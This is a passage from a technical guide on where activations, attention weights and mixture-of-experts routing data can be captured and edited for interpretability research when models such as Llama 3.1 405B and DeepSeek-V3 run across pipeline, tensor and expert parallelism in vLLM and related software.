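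The attention weights for one query add up to one, so at most ⌊1/τ⌋ of them can reach the threshold τ. With τ at 0.01, that is at most 100 weights per query, regardless of prompt length. The temporary list has room for 16 times the final number, and FlashInspect marks the output as incomplete if the list overflows. Blum and colleagues never saw an overflow.

In the FlashInspect paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 16,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, FlashInspect increased the average time between output tokens by 4.9%, while recomputing the scores increased it by 22.7%. Total throughput fell by 5.2% with FlashInspect and by 19.9% with recomputation. The 22.7% slowdown was not measured on vLLM Hook, which can postpone the recomputation until after the run and skip the heads and tokens that the researcher does not need. Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown for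 their plug-in, but neither paper compares the two systems directly.

The choice between FlashInspect and saving queries and keys depends mostly on the research question. FlashInspect suits monitoring that looks for a few strong connections in long prompts. It would return nothing for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 16,384 tokens, since each weight would be only about 0.00006. Saving queries and keys lets the researcher compute every weight for the chosen heads, which a careful study of one head requires, and change the analysis without rerunning the model. Under tensor parallelism, both methods produce each head's data on the rank that computes that head.

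Neither method changes the attention weights. To test what a head would do with a different attention pattern, a researcher can compute the head's output from edited attention weights and the stored value vectors, then write the result into the head's columns at the input to the output projection. For head 70 of Llama 3.1 405B on eight ranks, those are again columns 768 to 895 on rank 4.

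## Working across pipeline stages

In the two-machine arrangement of Llama 3.1 405B, each machine holds one pipeline stage of 63 consecutive layers. A researcher needs to know which stage holds a layer before reading or changing anything in it. vLLM numbers layers from zero, so stage 0 (ranks 0–7, on machine A) has layers 0 to 62, and stage 1 (ranks 8–15, on machine B) has layers 63 to 125.

Researchers are likely to encounter this arrangement on a supercomputer. The documentation for Discoverer, a supercomputer in Bulgaria, lists it as the standard configuration for two machines with eight H200 GPUs each. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes ongoing work to run GLM-5 on two machines with four GPUs each, also with one stage per machine.

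### What a stage holds and what it passes on

Stage 0 converts the input tokens to their starting vectors, then runs its layers. Stage 1 runs its own layers, applies the final norm, scores the possible next tokens and chooses one. Each stage stores attention keys and values only for its own layers.

On each rank, vLLM builds only the layers of that rank's stage and fills the other positions with placeholders that have no weights. Layer 40 therefore appears in the list of layers on rank 8, but only as a placeholder that vLLM skips during a run. PyTorch will attach a hook to the placeholder without an error, but the hook will never run. Only the hooks on ranks 0–7 receive data from layer 40.

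vLLM splits a 61-layer model such as DeepSeek-V3 into two stages of 31 and 30 layers, or four of 15, 15, 16 and 15, according to its *Pipeline Parallelism* guide for Huawei's Ascend processors. With four stages, counting from zero, layer 45 is on stage 2, but code that assumes 15 layers per stage would look for it on stage 3. Users can also set the division themselves, so reading each stage's first and last layer from the running model is safer than calculating them.

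Some training software assigns two separate groups of layers to one pipeline rank. NVIDIA's *Custom Pipeline Model Parallel Layout* documents an experimental option for this and applies it to a DeepSeek-V3-style model on 16 pipeline ranks. In that example, pipeline rank 3 holds layers 7, 8, 39 and 40, and the residual stream passes through most of the ranks twice.

At the end of layer 62, stage 0 sends the residual stream to stage 1. *深入 vLLM Pipeline Parallelism*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the source code, explains that vLLM still holds the stream in two parts at this point, `hidden_states` and `residual`, so both cross the network. Together they take 64 KB per token, or 268 MB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. Stage 0 needs the token chosen by stage 1 to start the next step, so stage 1 later sends back that token, but no activations.

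The way vLLM sends these tensors can hide a steering error. All eight ranks of stage 0 normally hold the same stream, so each sends only an eighth of it, and the ranks of stage 1 join the pieces with an all-gather. Suppose a hook at layer 40 mistakenly adds a steering vector on rank 0 only. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, rank 0 sends the rows for the first 512 tokens, so on stage 1 only those tokens carry the steering vector directly. All eight ranks of stage 1 hold identical copies of this stream, so comparing copies across ranks finds the error on stage 0 but not on stage 1.

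### Saving every layer for one prompt

Saving all 126 layers requires no extra communication between stages during the run. Rank 0 saves layers 0 to 62, rank 8 saves layers 63 to 125, and a program joins the two sets afterwards. At two bytes per number, each layer takes 134 MB for 4,096 tokens, so each stage saves about 8.5 GB.

In *vLLM-Lens*, an interpretability plug-in for vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute, one tensor-parallel rank captures activations from the requested layers and moves them to CPU memory. The plug-in collects them once the model has finished generating.

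The norm that adds the two parts of the stream after layer 62 belongs to layer 63, which is across the pipeline boundary on machine B. A hook that reads the stream inside the norms therefore captures the stream after layer 62 on rank 8, while a hook that reads layer outputs and adds the two parts itself captures it on rank 0.

vLLM's own feature for saving activations uses a different route. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it reuses the code for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check. A dummy draft model receives the chosen layers and stores them, and vLLM then writes them to a file. Schmitt-Ulms lists tensor and data parallelism on a single machine as supported. Extending the feature to pipelines would be expensive for a full capture, because vLLM runs draft models on the last stage. All 63 layers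 of stage 0 would have to cross the network, about 8.5 GB instead of the usual 268 MB.

### Using an early layer to decide a later edit

Suppose a probe at layer 20 scores a prompt for deception, and a hook at layer 80 adds a steering vector if the score is above a threshold. All eight of ranks 8–15 need the score before they start layer 80, because the edit has to run on all of them. If both layers were on stage 0, the hooks could share the score in local memory.

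The simplest solution is to send the score with the residual stream. vLLM sends the stream as a dictionary of named tensors, and a developer can add an entry for the score, provided the model's code on both stages handles it. The score then arrives with the right batch, without a separate message to coordinate. vLLM for Ascend does something similar for a draft model called DSpark, which reads intermediate layers of the large model. If one of those layers is on an earlier stage, the software relays its output to the last stage.

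A separate message for the score is riskier, because every send needs a matching receive. The table shows three ways this can go wrong.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Stage 0 sends the score only if it is above the threshold, but stage 1 always waits for it | Stage 1 stops at layer 80 the first time the score is low |
| Stage 0 uses a blocking send at layer 20, and stage 1 receives at layer 80 | Stage 0 can stop at layer 20, while stage 1 waits for the output of layer 62 |
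| Hooks at layers 40 and 100 each call an all-reduce over all 16 ranks | Ranks 0–7 stop at layer 40, while ranks 8–15 wait for the output of layer 62 |

In the first case, stage 0 continues briefly after stage 1 stops receiving. It then stops too, because before each step vLLM waits for its previous send between stages to complete. If there is only one request, stage 0 stops even sooner because it never gets the next token.

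In the other two cases, the stages deadlock because each waits for something that only the other can provide. There are equal numbers of sends and receives, so counting them would not reveal the problem. vLLM's *parallel state* documentation describes the plain `send` function as blocking, so a hook that uses it can deadlock this way.

To avoid these stalls, the decision to communicate should depend only on information that every rank has before the step begins, such as the request's settings. In the example, stage 0 should send the score at every step, and stage 1 should compare it with the threshold. An all-reduce inside a hook should include only the ranks that hold the hooked layer.

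Hooks also need their own communication group. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, matches messages between two ranks by order, without labels. If a hook shares vLLM's group and one score is missing, the hook may try to receive the next batch's residual stream instead.

A hang can have causes other than the hooks. The Ascend guide warns that mixture-of-experts models spread over several machines can hang at startup or later if the user combines pipeline and data parallelism on an Ethernet-based network. Running the same prompt without hooks shows whether the parallel setup itself works.

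### Patching in activations from an earlier run

When the donor activation comes from an earlier run, no extra data has to cross between stages during the receiver run. The donor vector for one token at layer 80 is 32 KB. It has to be on all of ranks 8–15 before layer 80 starts, even though only rank 8 may have saved it. vLLM-Lens handles steering vectors similarly, sending them to the workers when the request arrives.

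Loading the donor inside the hook is a mistake. If rank 11 is slow to read the file, the other seven ranks wait for it at the next all-reduce, and the rest of the pipeline waits behind them. If rank 11 cannot find the file and its hook leaves the activation unchanged, the run continues, but the copies of the residual stream no longer match. It is better to load the donor first and start the run only after every rank has confirmed that the donor is loaded.

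Donor files should be labeled with the layer's number in the whole model and stored where both machines can reach them. Suppose a researcher saves donors from DeepSeek-V3 split into stages of 31 and 30 layers, then changes the split to 32 and 29 because the last stage is short of memory. Layer 31 moves from stage 1 to stage 0, so a donor for that layer on machine B's local disk is now on the wrong machine.

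### Why captured tensors need labels

With only one prompt, one of the two machines is always idle. To keep both busy, inference software splits the work into small batches, called micro-batches, and starts the next one before the last has finished. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) describes micro-batches moving from one stage to the next at each iteration. Meta used two micro-batches when it tested Llama 3.1 405B on 16 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

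If P stages take equally long and process M batches once each, the idle share of the time is

(P − 1) ÷ (M + P − 1)

With two stages, this is a half for one batch and about 6% for sixteen. With two batches, A and B, that each generate several tokens, the schedule looks like this:

| Time | Stage 0 | Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, step 1 | idle |
| 2 | B, step 1 | A, step 1 |
| 3 | A, step 2 | B, step 1 |
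| 4 | B, step 2 | A, step 2 |

At time 3, rank 0 saves early-layer activations for prompt A while rank 8 saves late-layer activations for prompt B. Joining captures by time would mix the two prompts in one residual stream, which would still have the right shape and plausible values.

Each captured tensor therefore needs the request's identifier, the step number and the layer number, because A has a new capture at every step, and A and B both have a step 1. A long prompt may take several steps to process, so it helps to record which token positions each capture covers. If a probe score travels in a separate message, it should carry the same labels, or stage 1 might apply A's decision to B. vLLM gives each worker the identifiers of the requests in its current batch, and vLLM-Lens uses them to find each request's rows.

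### Edits that depend on a later layer

A researcher might want to reverse the earlier experiment and steer layer 20 according to a probe at layer 80. This is impossible in a single pass, even on one GPU. The score s depends on layer 80, which depends on the stream at layer 20:

first pass: h₂₀ → h₈₀ → s = probe(h₈₀)

second pass: h₂₀ + s·v → new h₈₀

By the time s is known, layers 21 to 79 have already used the unedited h₂₀ and stored keys and values based on it. The second pass has to recompute those layers, so it must not reuse the keys and values that vLLM stored in the first pass. In the two-stage arrangement, s also has to get from stage 1 back to stage 0. The researcher's main program can read s between passes and include it in the next request, which avoids a new connection between the ranks.

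If the score comes from text the model generated, the second pass should take that text as input. Otherwise the model may generate different words, and the comparison would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the new text. The edit also changes h₈₀, so the probe's score in the second pass will usually differ from s.

During generation, the score for one token can instead set the steering for the next. This adds less overhead because stage 0 already has to wait for stage 1 between tokens. However, it tests a different intervention, since the token that triggered the steering remains unedited.

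### Sending gradients back through the stages

Some methods need gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. Attribution patching, for example, uses them to estimate the effects of many patches at once. A backward pass computes gradients from the last layer to the first. For Llama 3.1 405B, stage 1 works back from the output to layer 63 and sends the gradient at the boundary to stage 0, which continues to layer 0. For 4,096 tokens at two bytes per number, this gradient is 134 MB. Both stages need activations from the forward pass, which they must keep or recompute.

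vLLM does none of this. It runs the model in PyTorch's inference mode, which saves time and memory by not recording the operations that a backward pass would need. Turning recording on inside a hook would not be enough, because the link between the stages carries no gradients. This is typical of inference engines. They can still estimate the effect of one chosen direction v by running the model twice, with and without a small added amount εv, and dividing the change in the output by ε. Each new direction needs another run, and rounding errors dominate if ε is too small.

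Training frameworks routinely send gradients between stages. In its 2026 report, NVIDIA describes Megatron Core as combining pipeline, tensor, expert, sequence and data parallelism for models with up to trillions of parameters. Megatron Core can also load a saved model into a different arrangement of ranks. The features NVIDIA lists are for training, such as load balancing and checkpoints, so researchers have to write the capture and editing code themselves. The listed features of FlexModel, an older package, include backward hooks and a function for gathering tensors across stages.

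Megatron Core can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. A forward hook in a recomputed layer then runs twice for each batch. A steering hook has to make the same edit both times, or the gradients won't match the computation that produced the output. A capture hook should save only one of the results.

Studying activations takes less compute and memory than training. NVIDIA estimates that a forward and backward pass takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, or 222 billion per token for DeepSeek-V3. About a third of these operations compute gradients for the weights. Freezing the weights avoids that work and saves the memory needed for weight gradients and the optimiser.

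## Where routing decisions and expert outputs can be captured and edited

Under tensor and pipeline parallelism, a researcher can tell before a run which rank will hold a given activation. Expert parallelism makes this impossible for expert outputs, because the router chooses each token's experts during the run. Each token's own rank still holds its residual stream and runs its attention and router, and hooks there work much as they would on a single GPU. Hooks on the experts' ranks are unreliable, but a researcher can usually avoid them.

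### One token's path through a DeepSeek-V3 layer

In the two-machine DeepSeek-V3 arrangement from the first section, each of the 16 ranks holds 16 routed experts per MoE layer, so expert i is on rank ⌊i ÷ 16⌋. The model's first three layers are dense, so only layers 3 to 60 (counting from zero) have a router.

Suppose a token's own rank is rank 3. That rank computes x, the normalised residual stream, and the router compares x with a learned vector eᵢ for each of the 256 experts. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation:

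sᵢ = sigmoid(x·eᵢ)  (the score, between 0 and 1)

choose the 8 experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (the sum of s over the 8 chosen experts)  (the gate weight)

Here bᵢ is expert i's selection bias, which is fixed after training. The model's published configuration also multiplies the gate weights by 2.5, so edits that set gate weights directly should use the same scale.

Say the router chooses experts 5, 20, 41, 50, 130, 135, 200 and 222. Expert 50 is on rank 3 itself. Four of the others are on machine B: 130 and 135 on rank 8, 200 on rank 12 and 222 on rank 13. DeepSeek's communication method sends one copy of the vector across the network to rank 11, the GPU in the same position on machine B. Rank 11 forwards it to ranks 8, 12 and 13 over the faster links inside the machine. The communication code adds up the results from machine B before sending them back across the network. Rank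 3 adds this sum to the results from machine A and the output of the shared expert, and the total goes into the residual stream.

The table lists what a hook can receive at each point. T is the number of tokens in a rank's own current batch, and R is the number of rows on an expert's rank. The number formats BF16, FP32 and FP8 use two bytes, four bytes and one byte per value, respectively.

| Point in the layer | Rank | Shape | Order of tokens | Format |
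|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router input x | own | T × 7,168 | batch order | BF16 |
| Router scores | own | T × 256 | batch order | BF16 or FP32 |
| Chosen expert numbers and gate weights | own | T × 8 each | batch order | integers; usually FP32 |
| Tokens after dispatch | experts' | R × 7,168 | by sending rank or by expert | FP8 with scale factors, or BF16 |
| Inner expert activations | experts' | R × 2,048 | by expert | depends on the kernel |
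| Expert outputs before combine | experts' | R × 7,168 | by expert, or one partial sum per token | BF16 |
| Routed output after combine | own | T × 7,168 | batch order | BF16 |
| Residual stream after the layer | own | T × 7,168 | batch order | BF16 |

"Batch order" means the order in which the inference program placed the tokens of its current requests. As with Llama, vLLM keeps the value in the last row as two separate tensors and adds them only at the next norm.

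DeepSeek's own deployment for processing prompts uses four-way tensor parallelism for attention and splits the tokens among the four ranks between blocks. Each token is then on only one of the four ranks, so code that saves data from only one rank misses three-quarters of the group's routing decisions.

### Token order after dispatch

vLLM's *Fused MoE Modular Kernel* describes two layouts for the tokens that a rank receives. The standard layout has one row per received token, accompanied by the token's expert numbers and gate weights. The batched layout has a separate block of rows for each local expert, and every block has room for the largest number of tokens that could arrive.

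Most of a batched tensor is usually empty. If each of 16 ranks sends up to 256 tokens, each expert's block needs 4,096 rows. Even if every rank sends the maximum and the router spreads the tokens evenly, an expert receives only 128 tokens. The other 97% of the block contains no valid data, so an average over all its rows is meaningless. A separate tensor records how many rows are valid for each expert.

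The layout depends on the communication backend. According to vLLM's *Fused MoE Kernel Features*, the high-throughput version of DeepSeek's DeepEP communication library produces the standard layout, while the low-latency version produces the batched one. Changing one command-line option can therefore break a hook written for one layout.

### Why hooks on individual experts fail

In a small research model, each expert may be a separate PyTorch module, so a researcher can attach a hook to a single expert. Fast software doesn't have a separate module for each expert. vLLM stores the weight matrices of all experts on a rank in stacked tensors and processes those experts in one call. NVIDIA's Megatron Core does the same by default. A PyTorch hook can run before or after that call, but not between two experts within it.

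Some kernels (single programs that run on the GPU) combine even more steps. vLLM supports "monolithic" kernels, which both select experts from the router's scores and run them. The chosen expert numbers may therefore never exist as a tensor that Python can read, though a hook can still save the scores and repeat the selection later. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* lists a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs that performs dispatch, expert computation and combine in one operation, so a hook cannot access anything between the router and the summed output.

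Even a hook placed directly after the expert call may receive the wrong quantity. In vLLM, some expert kernels multiply the outputs by the gate weights and add them up before returning, while others leave this to the combine step. In the example, experts 130 and 135 are both on rank 8. If the kernel on rank 8 does the weighting, the hook receives

g₁₃₀E₁₃₀(x) + g₁₃₅E₁₃₅(x)

and cannot separate the two. Kernels from Modular, a company that makes an inference engine, similarly merge the return to token order with the weighted sum.

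Megatron Core can apply the gate weight even earlier. For an expert with widening matrix W₁, nonlinear function φ and narrowing matrix W₂, NVIDIA's memory-saving version moves the gate weight inside:

g · W₂φ(W₁x) = W₂(g · φ(W₁x))

The outputs are equal if W₂ has no bias term. NVIDIA saves about 26 GB per GPU this way when training DeepSeek-V3. But the inner activations now include the gate weight. If an expert's neuron has the value 2.0 and the gate weight is 0.1, a hook in this version reads 0.2. The neuron would seem ten times weaker than in software that applies the weight later.

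Slower implementations avoid most of these problems. Megatron Core has a mode that runs the experts one at a time, which NVIDIA recommends for debugging. Hugging Face's "eager" backend loops over the chosen experts, and a researcher can switch to it without reloading the model. With Hugging Face's faster grouped backend on a GPU, the internal tensors change between the prompt and the generated text because the software automatically switches to another method after the prompt.

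### Matching expert rows to tokens

If a hook captures rows on an expert's rank, each row needs a label identifying its original token, because the rows come from several ranks and the software has usually sorted them by expert. The permutation records how the rows were sorted, so it can be used to restore their earlier order.

A small case with three tokens and two experts per token shows how. The router's choices are:

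| Token | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | expert 5 | expert 2 |
| 1 | expert 2 | expert 7 |
| 2 | expert 5 | expert 7 |

Reading the table row by row gives six token-expert pairs, numbered 0 to 5. Their expert numbers are 5, 2, 2, 7, 5, 7. Sorting the pairs by expert puts them in the order 1, 2, 0, 4, 3, 5, which is the permutation. For pair number n and k experts per token,

token = ⌊n ÷ k⌋

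choice = n mod k  (0 for the first choice)

The fourth row of the sorted tensor comes from pair 4, so it belongs to token 2 and its first-choice expert, expert 5. Without the permutation, a researcher might assign the row to token 1 or to token 3, which doesn't exist.

In vLLM, `moe_permute` performs this sorting, and its outputs include the index needed to reverse it. That index identifies a row among the tokens that the rank received. The dispatch step keeps a second record, which links each received token to its sending rank and its position there, so that combine can return the results. The index and the record have to come from the same layer and the same step as the captured rows.

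Some kernels do not build a sorted tensor. NVIDIA's *core.inference.moe.vllm fused moe* documents one that leaves the tokens in place and finds them through a table of indices, which serves as the permutation.

The result is easy to check because a row at an expert's input should equal the token's x on the token's own rank, apart from rounding. Comparing a few hundred rows will reveal a mistake in either record.

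For small experiments, Megatron Core can simplify the problem by dispatching tokens with an all-gather, because the ranks' batches then arrive in a known order. Each rank then picks out the tokens for its own experts. NVIDIA describes this method as simple but memory-intensive and suitable for small numbers of ranks.

### Experts that move during a run

The rule that expert i is on rank ⌊i ÷ 16⌋ holds only without load balancing. Some experts receive far more tokens than others, which overloads their GPUs while the rest wait. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that experts need not be equally busy as long as the GPUs are. Serving software can therefore copy heavily used experts and rearrange them among ranks without changing the model's weights.

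vLLM distinguishes logical experts, which are the model's own, from physical experts, which are the copies in GPU memory. With 32 extra copies, DeepSeek's 256 logical experts become 288 physical ones, or nine per GPU on 32 GPUs. This alone moves most experts: logical expert 200 would be on rank 25 without the copies, but starts on rank 22 with them. Each layer has its own map. vLLM's documentation gives an example with four logical experts, six physical ones and three ranks:

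| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MoE layer | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Second MoE layer | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

In the second layer, all three ranks hold a copy of expert 0. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) explains that such copies give the dispatch step a choice of destinations. A hook on rank 0 would capture only some of expert 0's tokens, and an edit there would apply only to those tokens.

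The maps also change while the model runs. DeepSeek's deployment updates its set of copied experts about every ten minutes. vLLM rearranges experts after a set number of steps, but its code starts the counter at three-quarters of that number, so the first rearrangement comes early. A hook that passed its tests at startup could soon be reading a different expert. Elastic expert parallelism, which vLLM (2026) introduced to add or remove workers without a restart, has the same effect.

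The simplest precaution is to switch off load balancing during experiments. If that is impossible, captures should store logical expert numbers, and any hook on a physical expert should read the current logical-to-physical map at every step. The same precautions apply when researchers change an expert's weights, because they have to change every copy, and a later rearrangement may copy the weights elsewhere or overwrite them.

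### Recomputing an expert's output on the token's own rank

For most purposes, a researcher needs a hook only on the token's own rank, because an expert's output depends only on its weights and x. The hook can save x, the eight expert numbers and the eight gate weights, and an analysis program can then load expert 130's weights and calculate g₁₃₀E₁₃₀(x). This takes less storage than saving eight outputs per token. The recomputed values will differ slightly from the originals unless the program uses the same rounding and kernels.

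The same idea works for edits, because the routed output y is a weighted sum. After combine, a hook on the token's own rank can change the term for one expert without touching the others:

remove expert i:  y ← y − gᵢEᵢ(x)

add a vector v to its output:  y ← y + gᵢv

replace its output with a donor's output d:  y ← y + gᵢ(d − Eᵢ(x))

Adding a vector requires only the gate weight. The other two edits require a local copy of the expert, which takes about 44 MB at one byte per parameter. The hook can edit a neuron inside the expert by running the copy twice, with and without the change, and adding the weighted difference to y. Copying every expert in one layer would take about 11 GB per rank, so edits to many experts in many layers are better suited to the slower software that runs one expert at a time.

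### What each edit changes

A researcher can make all six of the following edits on the token's own rank, where the tokens are still in batch order.

| Edit point | What changes in this layer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | possibly the chosen experts and all their gate weights | x and the shared expert's output |
| Chosen expert numbers | which experts run | x, the outputs of the experts that remain and, if the hook runs after the weights are calculated, the gate weights |
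| Gate weights | how much each expert contributes | the chosen experts and their unweighted outputs |
| One expert's output | one term of the sum | the chosen experts, the gate weights and the other terms |
| Summed routed output | everything the routed experts add | the routing decision, the shared expert's output and the incoming stream |
| Residual stream after the layer | the input to later layers | everything this layer computed |

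All six can change the routing in later layers, which complicates the interpretation of patching experiments.

The effect of removing expert 130 depends on the edit point. Setting its gate weight to zero after normalisation leaves the gate weights of the other seven selected experts unchanged, which tests what expert 130 contributed. Setting its score to minus infinity before selection brings in another expert and changes the gate weights of the other seven, so this edit tests how well that expert substitutes for 130.

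With data-parallel attention, only one rank holds a given token, so an edit runs once. If attention uses tensor parallelism without splitting the tokens, several ranks hold the same tokens and may each calculate the routing, so the edit must run on all of them. Otherwise, the edited rank might route a token to expert 200 while the rank that holds expert 200 still uses the original routing and doesn't run it for that token.

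### How the selection bias affects a forced choice

DeepSeek introduced the selection bias to keep experts evenly loaded during training. After each training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. It stopped these updates for the last 500 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens. If a researcher loads the model in training software and leaves the updates on, the routing will drift between runs.

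Because the bias affects selection but not the gate weights, there are several ways to force a choice, with different results. Take a layer with four experts, of which each token uses two. Experts A, B, C and D have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. B has a bias of −0.2 and the others have none, so the router chooses A and C even though B scores higher than C. A researcher now wants to force expert D:

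| Edit | Chosen | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, C | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Add 1 to D's bias | A, D | 0.89, 0.11 |
| Raise D's score to 0.9 | A, D | 0.47, 0.53 |
| Replace C with D after the weights are calculated | A, D | 0.62, 0.38 |

All three edits select D, but its gate weight ranges from 0.11 to 0.53. A researcher who changes only the bias may conclude that D does little, when its output just had little weight. Changing the score may fail to select an expert whose bias is much lower than its competitors', because a sigmoid never exceeds 1, however large its input.

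Captures should include both the scores without the bias, which determine the gate weights, and the scores with it, which show which experts came close to selection. A router layer in MaxText, Google's training library, has an option to return the scores without the bias for this kind of model.

### The limit on nodes

DeepSeek-V3 also restricts which combinations of experts a token may use. During training, each layer's experts were spread over eight nodes (machines), 32 on each, and a token could go to at most four nodes. The router ranked the nodes by the sum of the two highest expert scores on each, then chose the token's eight experts from the top four nodes. The released model keeps this rule but replaces the nodes with eight fixed groups of 32 experts. In the two-machine arrangement, each machine holds four groups, and a token is still limited to experts from four groups. Published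 inference code, including vLLM's, ranks the groups by scores that include the bias.

This rule can prevent a researcher from forcing the router to choose a particular expert, or make the edit change more than the researcher intended. Suppose the fourth-best group has two chosen experts with biased scores of 0.52 and 0.48, which sum to 1.00. The 0.48 is the lowest score among the eight chosen experts. The researcher wants to force the router to choose an expert in the fifth-best group, whose top scores are 0.50 and 0.40.

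- Raising the expert's score to 0.49 puts it above 0.48, but its group's sum is only 0.99. The group remains excluded, so the edit has no effect.
- Raising the score to 1.10 brings the group's sum to 1.60, and the group replaces the one with 1.00. The experts at 0.52 and 0.48 both drop out. The forced expert takes one of the places, and its neighbour at 0.50 takes the other.

Overwriting a chosen expert number after selection avoids both problems, since the limit no longer applies. But the token may then use experts from five groups, which never occurred in training, so an unusual output could come from that combination instead of from the forced expert. Choosing a replacement from the four groups already in use prevents this.

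Forcing every token to use a particular expert also creates a bottleneck. An average expert receives one token in 32, so the forced expert would receive 32 times the average load while the other ranks wait. If load balancing is on, vLLM may then copy that expert to more ranks during the experiment. DeepSeek-V3 does not drop tokens when an expert is overloaded, but some training software can, in which case the forced expert would process only some of its tokens.

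### The shared expert

The shared expert processes every token and has no gate weight, so it is normally straightforward to hook. In the two-machine arrangement, every rank has a complete copy and runs it on its own tokens in batch order. If the software splits the shared expert with tensor parallelism, the rules for a dense feed-forward block apply.

With some backends, vLLM saves time by computing the shared expert during the combine step. The shared output may therefore be ready before or after the routed output, so a hook that edits one cannot rely on the other being finished. It also matters whether a captured "MoE output" includes the shared expert's output. Setting the block's final output to zero removes both the shared and routed outputs.

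When the model generates text, DeepSeek's deployment adds the shared expert to each token's list as a ninth expert that the router always selects, and places copies of it on dedicated GPUs. The shared expert's output then returns in the same sum as the others, and a hook on its usual module may never run. To separate the shared output, a researcher can recompute S(x) on the token's own rank and subtract it from the sum. Code that expects eight expert numbers per token also needs to handle the ninth.

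### Low-precision dispatch

A remote expert may not receive exactly the x on the token's own rank. DeepSeek's training system rounds x to FP8 before dispatch and returns the expert outputs in BF16. It divides the 7,168 entries of x into 56 groups of 128 and gives each group its own scale factor, so one large entry affects precision only within its group.

If the largest entry in a group is 56, the scale factor is 56 ÷ 448 = 0.125, because 448 is the largest FP8 value in DeepSeek's format. An entry of 3.30 becomes 3.30 ÷ 0.125 = 26.4, which rounds to 26, and the expert effectively receives 26 × 0.125 = 3.25. A hook that reads the FP8 tensor without its scale factors would return 26.

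Small edits can disappear if a hook makes them after this rounding. Near 26, the available values are 24, 26 and 28, which correspond to 3.00, 3.25 and 3.50. Adding 0.05 to 3.25 and rounding again gives 3.25. Every entry is already at an available value, so rounding again removes a sufficiently small edit from all of them. If the hook adds the vector before rounding, some entries round to the next value instead, and much of the average effect survives.

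DeepSeek-V3's experts take FP8 inputs, so rounding to FP8 before dispatch need not add more error than rounding on arrival. vLLM rounds before or after dispatch, depending on the backend. A model whose experts normally run in BF16 would lose precision through FP8 dispatch. A fair comparison between donor and receiver runs should use the same dispatch setting for both.

### Compressed dispatch

In *Communicate the Change*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) send remote experts only a compressed description of how x has changed since an earlier layer. Their method, EchoMoE, relies on each block adding a fairly small update to the stream. In DeepSeek-V3, they found that a token's inputs to neighbouring MoE layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

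EchoMoE divides the MoE layers into groups of, for example, four. At the first layer of a group, the token's own rank sends the full x to every rank, and each rank stores it as a reference, z. At the next three layers, the own rank sends only a short code c, from which the expert's rank can reconstruct an approximation of x:

c = C(x − a⊙z)

x̂ = Dc + Gz

C, D and G are learned matrices, a is a learned vector and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The final version merges D and G into each expert's first matrix, so x̂ never exists as a tensor, and a hook at the expert's input receives z and c instead. Before sending results back, each machine sums its experts' weighted outputs and compresses the sum, so the individual experts' outputs can't be separated after combine.

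Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose stream has 2,048 entries. With codes of 512 numbers for dispatch and 768 for combine, traffic between machines fell by 58% and throughput rose by 22.6%. The average score on 18 benchmarks fell from 66.9% to 63.1%, even after further training on 4.3 billion tokens. When they compressed only dispatch, to 512 numbers, the score fell by 2.6 percentage points with the reference and 21.1 without it. On DeepSeek-V3, throughput rose by 15%, but they used random weights and measured only speed, so the effect on its accuracy is unknown.

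The router still reads the full x, so an edit can affect the router and the experts differently. If a researcher adds a steering vector v to the stream after the reference layer, the router and the residual stream receive all of v, but the experts receive only DCv, the part that survives compression. If the researcher adds v before the reference layer, z contains it too, and more of it can reach the experts. The same vector could have different effects at neighbouring layers just because of where a group begins.

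Patching has a related problem when it replaces x with a donor's x between two reference layers, because every rank still holds the receiver's z. The difference between the donor's x and the receiver's z may be much larger than the small changes the compressor was trained to encode, so the experts may receive a poor copy of the donor. Patching at a reference layer avoids this because that layer sends the donor's full vector and stores it as the new reference.

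## Keeping requests apart in batched and compiled execution

A hook on the right rank can still read or change activations from the wrong request. Inference programs process tokens from many requests together. They also save time by skipping computation for repeated text and by replaying recorded GPU operations without running Python. When any of this causes a hook to go wrong, the run usually finishes normally and the output looks plausible.

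### How vLLM packs requests into one tensor

Continuous batching forms a new batch for every forward pass, or step. New requests join at the next step, and finished ones leave. vLLM puts the tokens of all current requests end to end in one flat tensor, with one row per token.

Suppose requests A and C are generating answers when request B arrives with a six-token prompt. In the next step, A and C contribute one token each and B contributes six. After that, B is generating too. Then A finishes, and C takes its place at the front:

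| Step | Order of requests | Tokens from each | Boundaries | C's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 1, 7, 8 | 7 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | C, B | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |

vLLM keeps the boundaries in a tensor named `query_start_loc` and the order of the requests in a list named `req_ids`. A request's rows run from its own boundary up to, but not including, the next one. To steer only C, a hook looks up C's place in the list at every step and adds the vector to row 7, then row 2, then row 0. *vLLM-Lens* works this way. A hook that always edited row 2 would change B's second prompt token in step 1, C in step 2 and neither request in step 3.

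Patching also needs the token's position in its prompt. If a request's rows start at s, and vLLM had already processed c of its tokens and now processes n more, the token at position p (counting from zero) is at

row = s + p − c, provided that c ≤ p < c + n

Position 4 of B's prompt is therefore at row 5 in step 1. If p is less than c, the token has no row in this step, so a hook cannot edit it.

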